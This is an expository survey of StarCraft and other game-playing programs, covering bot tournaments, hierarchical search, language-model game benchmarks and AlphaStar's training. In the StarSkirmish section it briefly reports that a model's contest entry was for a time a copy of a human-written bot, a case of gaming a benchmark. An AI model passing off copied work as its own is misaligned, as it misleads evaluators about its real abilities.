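Most of the seven bots that Churchill and colleagues compare follow a script for strategy. Nova moves through stages that its programmer defined in advance, and BroodwarBotQ reads its build order from a file. UAlbertaBot is an exception because it searches for build orders. Strategic decisions are too rare for a bot to learn them easily by repetition, so programmers relied on their own knowledge of the game.

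Developers are still reworking these divisions. Steamhammer, a descendant of UAlbertaBot, inherited that bot's squads, and Scott (2026), in *Steamhammer*, writes that they have accumulated too much special-case code. Scott is replacing them with "teams", which can contain any kind of unit and are controlled by an "operations boss". Only a few teams exist so far, and the old combat module still controls most of the units not on a team.

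### Learning from past opponents

In a long tournament, a bot meets the same opponents many times and can use the same openings against them. Since 2012, the AIIDE organisers have let bots learn from these repeated matches by giving each one a folder to write to and a folder to read from. After each round, in which every pair of bots plays once, the tournament software copies the contents of each bot's write folder to its read folder.

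UAlbertaBot used these files to record how each opening had done against each opponent. It then chose an opening with a formula called UCB-1, which favours openings that have won often but also those the bot has rarely tried. The score of opening $i$ is

$$\frac{w_i}{n_i} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the bot has used the opening against this opponent, $w_i$ is how many of those games it won, and $N$ is the number of games it has played against the opponent in all. The bot plays the opening with the highest score. Here is an invented record after 20 games:

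| Opening | Games | Wins | Win rate | Bonus for few trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zealot rush | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.37 |
| Dragoon rush | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| Dark templar rush | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

The bot plays the dark templar rush next. That opening has the worst record, but three games are little evidence. If the bot loses, the opening's score falls to 1.48, and the bot switches to the dragoon rush, now at 1.50. If it loses that game and then another with the dark templar rush, the zealot rush will have the highest score.

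This kind of learning works because there is little to learn. In 2012, UAlbertaBot had three openings and nine opponents, and it ignored everything else about the state, including the map. It therefore needed only 27 records, one for each pairing of opening and opponent. It played about 184 games against each opponent, an average of 61 per record.

UAlbertaBot's win rate rose from 60% at the start of that tournament to 68.6% at the end. Churchill explains that the dragoon and dark templar openings were poorly implemented, and that the bot eventually learned always to choose the zealot rush. It would have come second instead of third if it had done so from the first game. Much of the improvement therefore came from dropping the two weaker openings.

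AIUR had more success. It chooses among six "moods", such as rushing, defending or expanding early, and comes to favour the ones that have worked against the current opponent. In 2015, its win rate rose from 63% early in the competition to 73% at the end, which put it in fifth place.

A record against one opponent does not help against the next, and it goes out of date if the opponent is also learning. It also takes many games to build. In December 2021, Steamhammer 3.5.11 won 66% of its games in SSCAIT, a student tournament with far fewer games than AIIDE. Scott's *tournament history* attributes this result to inadequate training data. The same version won 71% a year later with more data, although the opponents had also changed.

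Steamhammer also has a component called the evaluator, which Scott trains by machine learning. Scott leaves the trained data out of the public download, reasoning that other programmers' bots will play a different mix of opponents and so need to retrain the evaluator.

### Results at AIIDE

The first AIIDE competition, in 2010, was small enough for the organisers to run every game by hand. Overmind, from the University of California, Berkeley, won the full-game category, which was a knockout tournament. It relied on mutalisks, fast flying units that can attack while moving, which suits a program that can give orders to many units at once. Its creators didn't enter it again after finding that early attacks by any of the three races beat it easily.

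Since 2011, every bot in each competition has played every other bot many times. Churchill and Kelly, in *2017 Starcraft AI Competition Report and Results*, list the main rules: the fog of war is on, a game can last an hour, a bot that computes too slowly loses, and overall win rate determines the final ranking. The table shows the top two bots in eight of these competitions.

| Year | Bots | Winner | Runner-up |
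|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | Skynet, 88.9% | UAlbertaBot, 79.4% |
| 2012 | 10 | Skynet, 84.4% | AIUR, 72.2% |
| 2013 | 8 | UAlbertaBot, 84.5% | Skynet, 72.8% |
| 2014 | 18 | IceBot, 85.9% | Ximp, 84.6% |
| 2015 | 22 | Tscmoo, 88.5% | ZZZKBot, 87.8% |
| 2019 | 13 | Locutus, 90.2% | PurpleWave, 88.9% |
| 2021 | 10 | Stardust, 95.6% | BananaBrain, 79.7% |
| 2023 | 9 | BananaBrain, 84.5% | Stardust, 83.4% |

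ZZZKBot nearly won in 2015 with a single strategy, which was to attack with its first few zerglings, the cheapest Zerg fighters. Most opponents had no proper defence against this and lost within minutes. Tscmoo, the winner, had nearly a dozen strategies and learned which to use.

SAIDA, a bot from a team at Samsung, won the 2018 competition using rules that its programmers had written. Facebook's CherryPi, a largely hand-written program with learned components, came second. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* called the winner "old-school". The result shows that a hand-written bot could still beat the machine-learning entrants of the time. It is weaker evidence about how hand-written rules compare with machine learning, since both bots contained a great deal of hand-written code.

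A bot's ranking depends heavily on which other bots enter. In 2014, the organisers re-entered the previous year's version of any bot whose programmer had not updated it. UAlbertaBot, which had won in 2013, came seventh with the same code. In 2015, a new version of UAlbertaBot won more than half its games against every other bot but came fourth, because the leaders beat the weaker bots more reliably.

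BananaBrain finished first in 2023 despite losing 52% of its games against Stardust, according to Scott's results in *AIIDE 2023*. The organisers' slides, *AIIDE2019 StarcraftAICompetition*, give a more extreme example from 2017, when the top ten bots formed a complete circle in which the first beat the second, the second beat the tenth, and so on until the seventh beat the first.

A bot can win often against other bots and still play poorly by human standards. In their survey, which covers the early competitions, Ontañón and colleagues report that the best bots ranked between D and D+ on iCCup, an online ladder for human players. Average amateurs ranked between C+ and B, and professionals between A− and A+.

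The field has shrunk since 2017, when 28 bots took part. Steamhammer came sixth of ten in 2024, winning 51% of its games, and sixth of eleven in 2025, winning 49%. Scott prepared a new version for the 2026 competition in October, but no ranking was available as of early December. Steamhammer's rating when playing a random race had fallen on BASIL, a continuous online ladder for bots, even though its play had improved. Scott attributes the drop to the other bots getting better rapidly, probably because their programmers were using AI to write code.

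### The same bots on unfamiliar maps

AIIDE used the same ten maps every year from 2011 to 2015 and announced them in advance, so programmers could test their bots on them. CIG, a conference on computational intelligence in games, held a rival competition and kept its maps secret until the start. Many bots entered both, so comparing their results gives a rough test of transfer to new maps.

Skynet won both the AIIDE and CIG competitions in 2012, and AIUR and UAlbertaBot took the next two places, in a different order at each. Churchill and colleagues conclude from these results that the best bots don't depend very much on knowing the maps beforehand. In 2014, CIG used 20 secret maps, and the top four bots finished in the same order as at AIIDE. Low dependence on known maps fits the way the bots work, since a rule such as "retreat if the simulation predicts a loss" doesn't refer to any particular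 map.

Other parts of the bots did depend on the map. Many crashed when the organisers changed the map's size from the usual 128 by 128 squares. Xelnaga, a modified version of AIUR, won about 70% of its games against Skynet on maps with three starting positions, usually by sending dark templars to kill Skynet's workers. It did worse on maps with six, where the enemy base is harder to find. It also consistently lost to the original AIUR.

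### Bots that language models write

In 2026, several projects tested language models by having them write strategy-game bots. LLM Skirmish (2026) uses a game based on Screeps, which people play by writing JavaScript. Each side starts with one soldier, three workers and a building that produces units, and wins by destroying the other side's building. Five models played five-round tournaments, writing a new script for each round. From the second round on, they could study the results of their own previous matches before writing.

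Claude Opus 4.5 won the most matches, 85 out of 100, and GPT 5.2 came second with 68. LLM Skirmish tested whether the scripts improved by matching all 125 against one another in 7,750 simulated games. Between the first round and the fifth, the average win rate rose by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT 5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

By contrast, Gemini 3 Pro's short, aggressive first-round scripts won 70% of their games, more than any other model's, but its later scripts won only 15%. It had loaded more of the earlier results into its context than the other models did, and LLM Skirmish suggests that this excess may have harmed its performance.

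The match results may not fully explain why four of the models improved. Each new round also gave them another chance to write the program, and LLM Skirmish doesn't report a comparison in which models revised their scripts without seeing results. All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) uses StarCraft itself. Nine models each had five one-hour attempts to write a Protoss bot in C++, starting from a bot that could only mine. They also received the code of three demonstration bots, a map analyser and a combat simulator, so they didn't have to invent the fight-or-retreat calculation that UAlbertaBot's programmers had added by hand. They could play practice games and read reports on them.

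Each finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents: the demonstration bots and ten human-written bots. GPT-6 Astra had the best average score, and GPT-6.1 Sol came second. GPT-6 Astra's bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, which people had spent far longer than an hour developing.

The number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest opponents was the best predictor of its score. The three leading models began playing these opponents early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 out of 100 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. This pattern doesn't prove that practising against strong opponents caused the better scores, because stronger models may also be better at choosing how to practise.

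The models could practise against the same 13 opponents they faced in the final test. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on one of three maps, each with only two starting positions, so a bot could tell at once where the enemy was. StarSkirmish therefore measures how well a model can prepare for known opponents in a narrow version of the game, and McPheeters notes that tournaments for human-written bots are much harder. According to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's entry in a live StarSkirmish contest that October was for a time a copy of Stardust, until McPheeters restored the model's own code. Any games the copy played therefore measured the skill of Stardust's human author.

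Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* describes 171 matches in which models played StarCraft directly instead of writing a bot. None of them got beyond beginner level. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based, and the enemy destroyed them while they were still reasoning. The most successful version of GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its games against other models at 12.6 actions per minute, fewer than even slow human players make. A model that writes a bot avoids this delay because it does its reasoning before the match, and the finished code can react to every frame.

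### Which part of a bot wins

A competition shows which complete bot won the most games under the same conditions. It rarely shows why, because programmers change many parts of a bot between competitions and seldom enter versions that differ in only one part.

In 2013, UAlbertaBot won 67.4% of its games at CIG and 84.5% at AIIDE a few weeks later, against nearly the same opponents. A technical problem had prevented bots from saving files at CIG, and Churchill and colleagues presume that the loss of learning put UAlbertaBot at a disadvantage. But Churchill writes in his history of the bot that the new version wasn't ready for CIG, so the team entered the previous year's. The improvement at AIIDE could have come from the learning, the new code or both.

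The contribution of the combat simulator, SparCraft, is just as hard to determine. Churchill and colleagues say that the team added it in 2013 and that this and some bug fixes led to the victory at AIIDE. But Churchill elsewhere dates the addition to 2012, when the bot came third and won a smaller share of its games than in 2011. If that date is right, adding the simulator was not enough to win. It may still have helped, since AIUR's defence had improved in the meantime and UAlbertaBot was wasting games on its two weaker openings. Measuring the simulator's effect would require running the same version of UAlbertaBot with and without it, on the same maps and against unchanged opponents.

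## Experiments on splitting decisions into levels

Researchers have run ablations, or similar experiments, on programs that split decisions into levels, a design called hierarchical decomposition. An ablation is an experiment that runs a program with and without one of its parts.

### Skills with a start and an end

The usual mathematical form of a lower-level skill is the option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced in 1999. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, give a version for games in which the player sees only part of the state. It refers to the history $h$, the record of what the player has observed and done so far. An option $\omega$ has three parts:

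- a set $\mathcal{I}_\omega$ of histories from which the skill may start
- a policy $\pi_\omega(a \mid h)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ while the skill is running
- a termination function $\beta_\omega(h)$, which gives the probability that the skill ends at that point

In Minecraft, a skill for chopping down a tree might start whenever a tree is in view. Its policy would make the player walk to the trunk and hit it, and the skill would end when the player has the wood or a monster attacks. The higher level would then choose another skill.

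If chopping takes 200 steps, the higher level makes one decision instead of 200. It also needs much less information about the state, so similar situations recur more often, as with any state abstraction.

### The cost of searching with and without squads

Levels can also reduce the number of alternatives a program has to compare at one moment. Suppose it controls eight units and each has five possible actions. The number of joint actions, meaning ways to give all eight an order at once, is

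$$5^8 = 390{,}625.$$

Now suppose the program divides the units into two squads of four and considers three objectives for each squad, such as attacking, defending and retreating. For each objective, it tries all $5^4 = 625$ joint actions of that squad and keeps the best. This takes

$$2 \times 3 \times 625 = 3{,}750$$

evaluations. The program then compares the $3 \times 3 = 9$ combinations of objectives, for a total of 3,759, which is about 1% of the original number. The saving grows as the program looks further ahead. Over two moves there are about 150 billion sequences for the eight units together, but only about 2.3 million evaluations for the squads.

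The smaller search misses plans that need both squads to coordinate move by move. Suppose an enemy unit will destroy a squad unless all eight of the player's units shoot it at the same moment. One squad's four shots aren't enough, so each squad's search keeps some other action, and none of the nine combinations has all eight units shooting that enemy. A programmer could add "shoot that unit together" as an objective, but only after realising that it is needed.

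### Hierarchical adversarial search

Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2014), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Search Applied to Real-Time Strategy Games*, used a similar division in SparCraft, an approximate simulator of StarCraft fights. They designed a top layer to choose objectives for winning the game, a middle layer to assign units to those objectives, and a bottom layer to move the units. They built only the lower two layers and gave the middle one a fixed list of objectives: destroy the enemy's bases and defend the player's own.

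The middle layer first picks a few of these objectives and ranks them by priority. Each unit receives a score, or "bid", for each objective, based on its distance from the target and the damage it would probably deal and take there. The program assigns the units with the highest bids to the first objective until it estimates an 80% chance of success, then moves on to the next. It also works out possible assignments for the opponent.

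The program then groups opposing units that are likely to meet, which splits the battle into several smaller ones. Simple scripts play these out in the simulator. When a script completes an objective or can no longer complete it, or when a time limit passes, the program puts the small battles back together and considers new assignments. It repeats this to look further ahead, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Once the program has chosen a plan, the bottom layer searches for the actual moves in each small battle separately.

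In an example from Stanescu and colleagues, the blue player has twelve units. Three defend the base on the left, one defends the middle base, and eight attack an enemy base on the right. Four red units heading for the middle base then come within range of the eight attackers. The program can no longer treat these as separate battles, so it makes a new plan that sends nine units to attack the enemy's middle base. Replanning handles battles that merge, but the bottom layer still can't find a move whose value depends on a move in another battle.

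The program played against three existing search programs on four maps of 128 by 72 tiles, all without obstacles. Each side had three bases and between 12 and 72 units, and each program had 40 milliseconds to choose a move, slightly less than one frame of StarCraft. The programs fought 60 battles for each army size.

Two of the opponents, Alpha-Beta and UCT, search through the moves of all the units together. The hierarchical program tied with them when each side had 12 units, but won more than 90% of battles with 48 units a side and 98% with 72. The third opponent, Portfolio Search, saves time by choosing among scripted behaviours for the units. It did better than the hierarchical program in the smaller battles and worse only with 72 units a side.

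In another test, Stanescu and colleagues used Alpha-Beta as the bottom layer and played this hierarchical version against ordinary Alpha-Beta, which is close to an ablation of the middle layer. With 72 units a side, the hierarchical version won when its opponent had twice as much computing time, but lost when the opponent had three times as much. Splitting the battle therefore helped more than doubling the computing time but less than tripling it, although they ran only ten battles at each setting.

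This suggests that the levels helped mainly by letting the search finish in the time available. Ordinary Alpha-Beta followed a script whenever it couldn't finish searching even one move ahead, so it lost some of the large battles while playing the script's moves.

### Puppet Search and NaiveMCTS

Barriga, one of the three researchers, later tested a strategic level and a tactical level separately and together. The strategic level is Puppet Search, which Barriga Richards (2017) describes in *Search, Abstractions and Learning in Real-Time Strategy Games* as a search over scripts. A script can play the whole game, but its programmer leaves some decisions open, such as whether to expand or attack. Puppet Search tries different options for these decisions, runs the scripts forward in a simulator to see where each option leads, and picks the most promising one.

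If each player has three choices at a time and the program looks two choices ahead for each player, it has to compare only $3^4 = 81$ futures, however many units there are. The scripts handle details such as finding paths and ordering buildings, but they also limit how well the units can fight.

The tactical level, NaiveMCTS, samples sequences of low-level actions and spends more time on those that turn out well. It is good at combat in small scenarios but doesn't scale to the maps of commercial games.

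Barriga Richards combined Puppet Search and NaiveMCTS by dividing the computing time between them. Puppet Search first chooses a strategy, which gives every unit an order. NaiveMCTS then searches for better orders for the units that are fighting the enemy and leaves the other orders unchanged.

In µRTS, a simplified strategy game for research, the combined program had a higher win rate than Puppet Search alone, NaiveMCTS alone and other leading µRTS programs. Neither level did as well alone, so the result can't be due entirely to one strong component. Barriga Richards left hidden information to future work, so the result offers little evidence about strategy under a fog of war.

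Barriga Richards then trained a neural network to predict Puppet Search's choices. The network was much faster, which left more time for tactical search with NaiveMCTS, and the new combination played even better. Because the network imitated Puppet Search, the improvement probably came from the extra tactical search rather than better strategy. Running the network without giving NaiveMCTS the extra time would test this.

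*Outcome Prediction and Hierarchical Models in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Stanescu, 2019) summarises work on hierarchical adversarial search and Puppet Search. Both performed about as well as the best scripted and search-based programs on small maps, and better on larger ones. This is what we would expect from the squad calculation, because a program gains little from a smaller search when it has time to run the full one.

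### Learned levels in full StarCraft II matches

Both methods look ahead in a simulator, but researchers have no exact simulator of StarCraft. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the program can learn from the game itself.

*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft* (Pang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a program with two levels of neural networks. The upper network chose which lower network to use, and the lower networks managed the base and the fighting by choosing among "macro-actions", short sequences of commands extracted automatically from expert play. On a 64 by 64 map with a restricted set of units, the program won over 93% of its matches against level 7 of the game's built-in opponent, the strongest that doesn't cheat. Training took two days on one machine.

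Liu and colleagues improved the design in 2022. Their program won 96%, 97% and 94% of its matches against levels 8, 9 and 10, which receive unfair advantages such as extra resources. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Command* that the program learned without initial supervised training. However, the macro-actions still contained human knowledge.

These win rates don't show how much the levels contributed, because the programs also benefited from the macro-actions and from a curriculum of progressively harder opponents. Isolating the effect of the levels would require training a single network with the same macro-actions, opponents and amount of practice.

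Tencent's *TStarBots* (Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes two agents. TStarBot1 used reinforcement learning to choose from one flat list of macro-actions, while TStarBot2 followed hand-written rules arranged in levels. Because only one of them learned, comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of levels. Both beat the built-in opponent at all ten difficulty levels, in Zerg-against-Zerg matches on a single map.

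This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the levels either, because only one of the programs learned. Even the "flat" program relied on hand-written code to carry out its macro-actions, so it also had a lower level. Still, it beat the built-in opponent without several levels of strategic choice.

### A language model as commander

Ma and colleagues put a language model above a behaviour tree, a branching set of hand-written rules that turns a strategy into commands. Before the match, a human player discusses the plan with the model, which recommends one of several ready-made strategies. During the match, the player can ask for changes by voice, such as switching to an army of flying units. The model uses a summary of the game state to suggest an adjustment, and the system changes the behaviour tree if the player agrees. The player can still use the mouse and keyboard.

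Twelve people tested the system, playing Zerg against level 6 of the built-in opponent. Each played three matches with the system and three without.

| Players | Wins without the system | Wins with it |
|---|---|---|
| Four novices | 0% | 42% |
| Four intermediate players | 58% | 75% |
| Four experts | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on only 12 matches, so the intermediate players' improvement amounts to two extra wins. The experts already had a perfect record against this opponent, so their win rate couldn't rise.

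The novices' improvement is larger, but it may have little to do with the language model. The behaviour tree could manage much of the game for them, and it might have won as often with one fixed strategy. Ma and colleagues only compared the whole system with no system. Separating the effects of the two levels would take a third set of matches in which players had the behaviour tree but no language model.

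### Supplied skills in NetHack

Cupiał and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in NetHack, a turn-based game in which the player explores a dungeon of more than 50 levels to find an amulet and bring it back to the surface. The software generates a new dungeon each time, and a single mistake can end the game.

The researchers wrote a library of 78 skills in Python, including exploring a level, fighting a nearby monster and picking up armour. Each skill can start at any time and ends when it finishes its task or when something unexpected happens, such as the player losing health.

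They then had 14 language models play in three ways: with only the game's primitive actions, such as taking one step, with only the skills, and with both. Everything else stayed the same, including the observation format and the software that stored the map. The table gives averages over the 14 models, none of which was trained on the game for this test.

| Measure | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
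|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

With skills, the models got nearly three times as far as with primitive actions, at 14% of the cost. The cost fell because ordinary code carried out most of the steps, so the language model was called about one-fifth as often. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% with primitive actions. It still did not come close to finishing the game, and it is well behind the best models of late 2026.

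The researchers also trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using the same number of updates whether the models played with primitive actions, skills, or both. The average depth rose from 1.1 to 1.5 dungeon levels with primitive actions, from 2.5 to 5.2 with skills, and from 1.6 to 4.9 with both. Skills therefore gave the models a better start and also helped them learn.

Part of this advantage may come from training on more gameplay, since each model made the same number of decisions per update but one skill can carry out many primitive actions. However, the models with skills also learned faster per hour of training, so the way the researchers counted practice doesn't fully explain the advantage.

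The comparison shows that this library helped, but not that splitting decisions into levels helps by itself. The skill for fighting monsters leaves the model fewer decisions to make, but it also contains a programmer's knowledge of how to fight. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving the models that use primitive actions the same knowledge in the form of written advice.

### What slow planning costs when the game keeps running

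NetHack is turn-based, so the game doesn't advance until the player acts. In a real-time game, a higher level that takes time to decide carefully may send its order after the situation has changed. Researchers have measured the effect of this delay by having the same model play the same game twice, once with the game paused while the model thinks and once with it running.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on RealtimeBench, which includes versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models read a text description of the state and choose from a list of legal actions. While a model is thinking, its previous command stays in force. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe in the state it had been given. Its answer took 0.8 seconds, and by then the snake had moved on, so the turn led straight into a deadly obstacle.

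Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which was built for fast decisions and took about half a second. Luo and colleagues' survey reports a similar comparison for Gamer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,400 hours of recorded play. All scores run from 0 to 100, but the two comparisons use different games.

| Comparison | Model | Paused | Running |
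|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeBench | GPT-6.1 Sol | 43.9 | 1.5 |
| RealtimeBench | Jev | 28.3 | 13.5 |
| Gamer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
| Gamer | Gamer | 33.9 | 29.5 |

In both comparisons, the slower model was better when the game paused and worse when it didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol's score in Tetris fell from 57 to 0. A fast policy may lose much less. Luo and colleagues report that Gamer's average score over four public benchmarks fell by 4.4 points, compared with 34.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

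Faster models do not always play better when the game keeps running while they think. *Orak* (2025) tested three models in StarCraft II. Against an easy opponent, all three had perfect scores when the game paused, but only GPT-4o did when it kept running, even though it took 27 seconds per step and GPT-4o mini took 20. All three scored zero against a hard opponent in the running game. *OmniGameArena* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest average win rate in a contest where the game clock ran while models thought, even though it was the slowest model. Its rivals needed four to seven seconds per decision, which was too slow to exploit its delay fully.

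These comparisons measure a problem that levels might solve, but they don't test the solution, because each model played alone. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) comes closer to testing it. Its AgileThinker system runs a fast reasoner and a slow one at the same time. In versions of Freeway, Snake and the cooking game Overcooked, the pair did better than either kind of reasoning alone as the games became harder and the time pressure grew. As with Puppet Search and NaiveMCTS, testing each part separately makes it easier to attribute the improvement to the combination.

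### What an ablation can and cannot show

Pan and colleagues also tried moving the slow level out of the match. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures, tried out alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions. Jev tested draft instructions in practice games, then played by the final version without further help. After two rounds, Jev's average score in running games had risen from 13.5 to 24.2.

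To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed the teacher's practice, Jev's practice or both from a single round of this process.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Jev with its original instructions | 13.51 |
| Neither kind of practice | 13.08 |
| Only the teacher practises | 14.14 |
| Only Jev practises | 13.07 |
| Both practise | 19.35 |

Removing the teacher's practice from the full version lowers its score by 6.3 points, and removing Jev's lowers it by 5.2. Together these drops total 11.5 points, about twice the full version's gain of 5.8. The two kinds of practice work mainly in combination, so the gain can't be meaningfully divided between them. The versions also differed in total practice, which may account for some of the differences in score.

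An ablation can show that a part contributed to a particular program, but the size of its contribution depends on what else is in the program and on the test. Stanescu and colleagues, for example, found no advantage over Alpha-Beta in battles with 12 units a side, but an overwhelming one with 72 units.

Removing a level from a trained program can exaggerate that level's importance, because the other parts have adapted to it. A fairer test is to train a version without the level from the start, with the same amount of practice. Even if that version performs worse, the level may still not be necessary, because another training method or much more practice might make up for its absence.

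### Do hand-drawn levels fix mistakes in place?

A common objection to levels is that a programmer has to decide in advance where to divide the game, and the program can't correct any mistakes in that division. If the list of skills lacks something essential, a higher level that can use only those skills will never learn to do it. The same problem arises when a state abstraction merges situations that require different actions.

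In *LiveCraft*, Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave language models basic tools for local actions in Minecraft, such as mining a block. A second version of the toolset added automatic routines for longer jobs in the ordinary survival game, such as collecting materials and fighting the dragon at the end. In running games, these routines raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score on survival tasks from 51.2 to 98.9.

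On 20 maps made by players, which included mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose only from 28.4 to 39.6, and the other three models gained less than four points. The routines suited the tasks their programmers had in mind and helped much less with other tasks. They also came with information about objects hidden from view, so even the gain on survival tasks wasn't entirely due to the extra level.

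The experts who tried Adaptive Command may have run into a similar limit. Ma and colleagues rated how well the system followed instructions on a five-point scale, giving it 2.8 for experts, 4.1 for novices and 4.4 for intermediate players. They suggest that the experts' strategies and instructions were more sophisticated. They also acknowledge that relying on a behaviour tree may limit how well the system can play.

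One reply to the objection is that a program can bypass its levels. In the NetHack study, models with access to both skills and primitive actions made 95% as much progress as those with skills alone, at 2.3 times the cost. When Cupiał and colleagues removed one family of skills at a time, the damage was generally smaller for models that also had primitive actions.

In one game, GPT-5 entered a vault and a guard demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for this. After trying several other skills without success, the model used primitive actions to drop the gold and walk out along the corridor, then went back to the skill for exploring. Bypassing the skills this way works only if the higher level detects that they are failing, and in StarCraft the opponent might win before it does.

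Programs can also learn the levels themselves. Pang and colleagues took their macro-actions from expert play instead of writing them by hand, although they still chose to separate managing the base from fighting. Barriga Richards's network learned to make strategic choices from a search that used hand-written scripts, so it could miss options that the scripts left out.

A language model might also write the lower level. In *Cultivating Gaming Sense for Yourself*, a model that can interpret images acts as a developer, creating separate modules for tasks such as shooting and combat. These modules react while the game is running, so the model doesn't choose every action. Creating modules also lets the model add a skill that no human programmer supplied.

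Even strong models struggled, however, when Tong, Zhang and Qi (2026) asked them to write programs to play 16 games in four genres for *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* Cupiał and colleagues regard learning skills as an open problem too, so they supplied the skills themselves. So far, there is better evidence that a program can work around a hand-designed level of decisions than that it can do without a human designer.

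## AlphaStar and training on the full game of StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II with a single neural network that handles both strategy and unit control, with no hand-designed division between them. The network gives every order, from training the first worker to pulling a wounded soldier out of battle. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind trained one such network for each of the game's three races and tested all three against people on the game's public ladder.

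### Building an order in parts

At each step, the network receives a list of visible units, an overview map and figures such as its stock of minerals. It also has a memory, so something a scout saw a minute ago can still affect the next order. There are about $10^{26}$ possible orders at each step, too many to compare one by one.

The network therefore puts each order together in parts. It picks what to do, how long to wait before looking at the game again, which units should act and where, and each choice depends on the ones before it. Leaving out some minor parts, the probability of an order is

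$$P(\text{what}) \times P(\text{when} \mid \text{what}) \times P(\text{who} \mid \text{what, when}) \times P(\text{where} \mid \text{what, when, who}).$$

To build a gateway, for example, the network chooses "build gateway", then a delay, a worker and a site. If each part had 100 options, there would be 100 million possible orders, but the network would only have to compare 100 options four times.

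### Learning from recordings first

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people by predicting each order that players gave in 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%. Further training on 16,000 matches won by much stronger players raised its win rate against level 7 of the built-in opponent from 87% to 96% in Protoss-against-Protoss matches. On the ladder, this imitation-only version rated above 84% of human players.

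Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The difficulty was finding new strategies. A network that already fights well with ground units will use aircraft badly at first and lose. Those losses will steer it back to ground units before it has learned to use aircraft.

The recordings helped here too. For each recorded match, the team made a summary, called $z$, of the player's first 20 units and buildings and everything the player used during the match. In some training matches, the network received a randomly chosen $z$ and earned extra reward for following it. Part of this reward depended on edit distance, the fewest changes needed to turn one list into another. If the player built a pylon, a gateway and a second gateway, and the network built a pylon, a gateway and a forge, the distance would be 1.

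Training also penalized the network whenever its choices differed from those of the imitation policy. In other training matches, the network had no $z$ and chose its own strategy, as it later did on the ladder.

### A league of opponents

A program trained by plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock learns to play paper against itself, then scissors, and then rock again. It keeps beating its latest version but loses the ability to beat older ones.

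One remedy is to save old versions and play against all of them equally often, but this wastes many matches on opponents that the program already beats. AlphaStar's main training rule favours the opponents it finds hardest. If $w_B$ is its win rate against a saved opponent $B$, the chance of playing $B$ next is

$$\frac{(1-w_B)^p}{\sum_C (1-w_C)^p},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents and a larger $p$ concentrates the matches on the hardest. A second rule replaces $(1-w)^p$ with $w(1-w)$, which favours opponents of about equal strength. It is useful for a program that is losing so often that it learns little from its hardest opponents. The table shows how each rule would divide matches among three opponents.

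| Win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | $(1-w)^2$ | $w(1-w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Choosing among old versions of one program still gives limited variety, so the team trained a league of 12 agents. Each race had a main agent, which trained to beat all the others, a "main exploiter" and two "league exploiters". The main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, while the league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The team regularly reset the main exploiters to the imitation policy to start a new search, and sometimes did the same with the league exploiters.

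Suppose a main agent has stopped building units that can detect invisible enemies. An exploiter might discover that it can beat the main agent 80% of the time with dark templars, which are invisible. Once the league saves a copy of that exploiter, the main agent will play against the copy often until it learns to build detectors. A main agent playing only against itself might never make dark templars, and so never discover this weakness.

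Main agents spent 35% of their matches on self-play, 50% on saved opponents from the whole league, and 15% on past main exploiters and older main agents they could no longer beat. After 44 days the league contained almost 900 saved players. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents.

### What each part of the training contributed

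The team tested the parts in a smaller experiment, with Protoss against Protoss on one map and 10 billion steps of training. The ratings below are on an Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. From the third row on, each version adds one part to the version above it.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
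| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| Adding the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| Adding sampled build orders | 1,540 |
| Adding main exploiters | 1,693 |
| Adding league exploiters | 1,824 |

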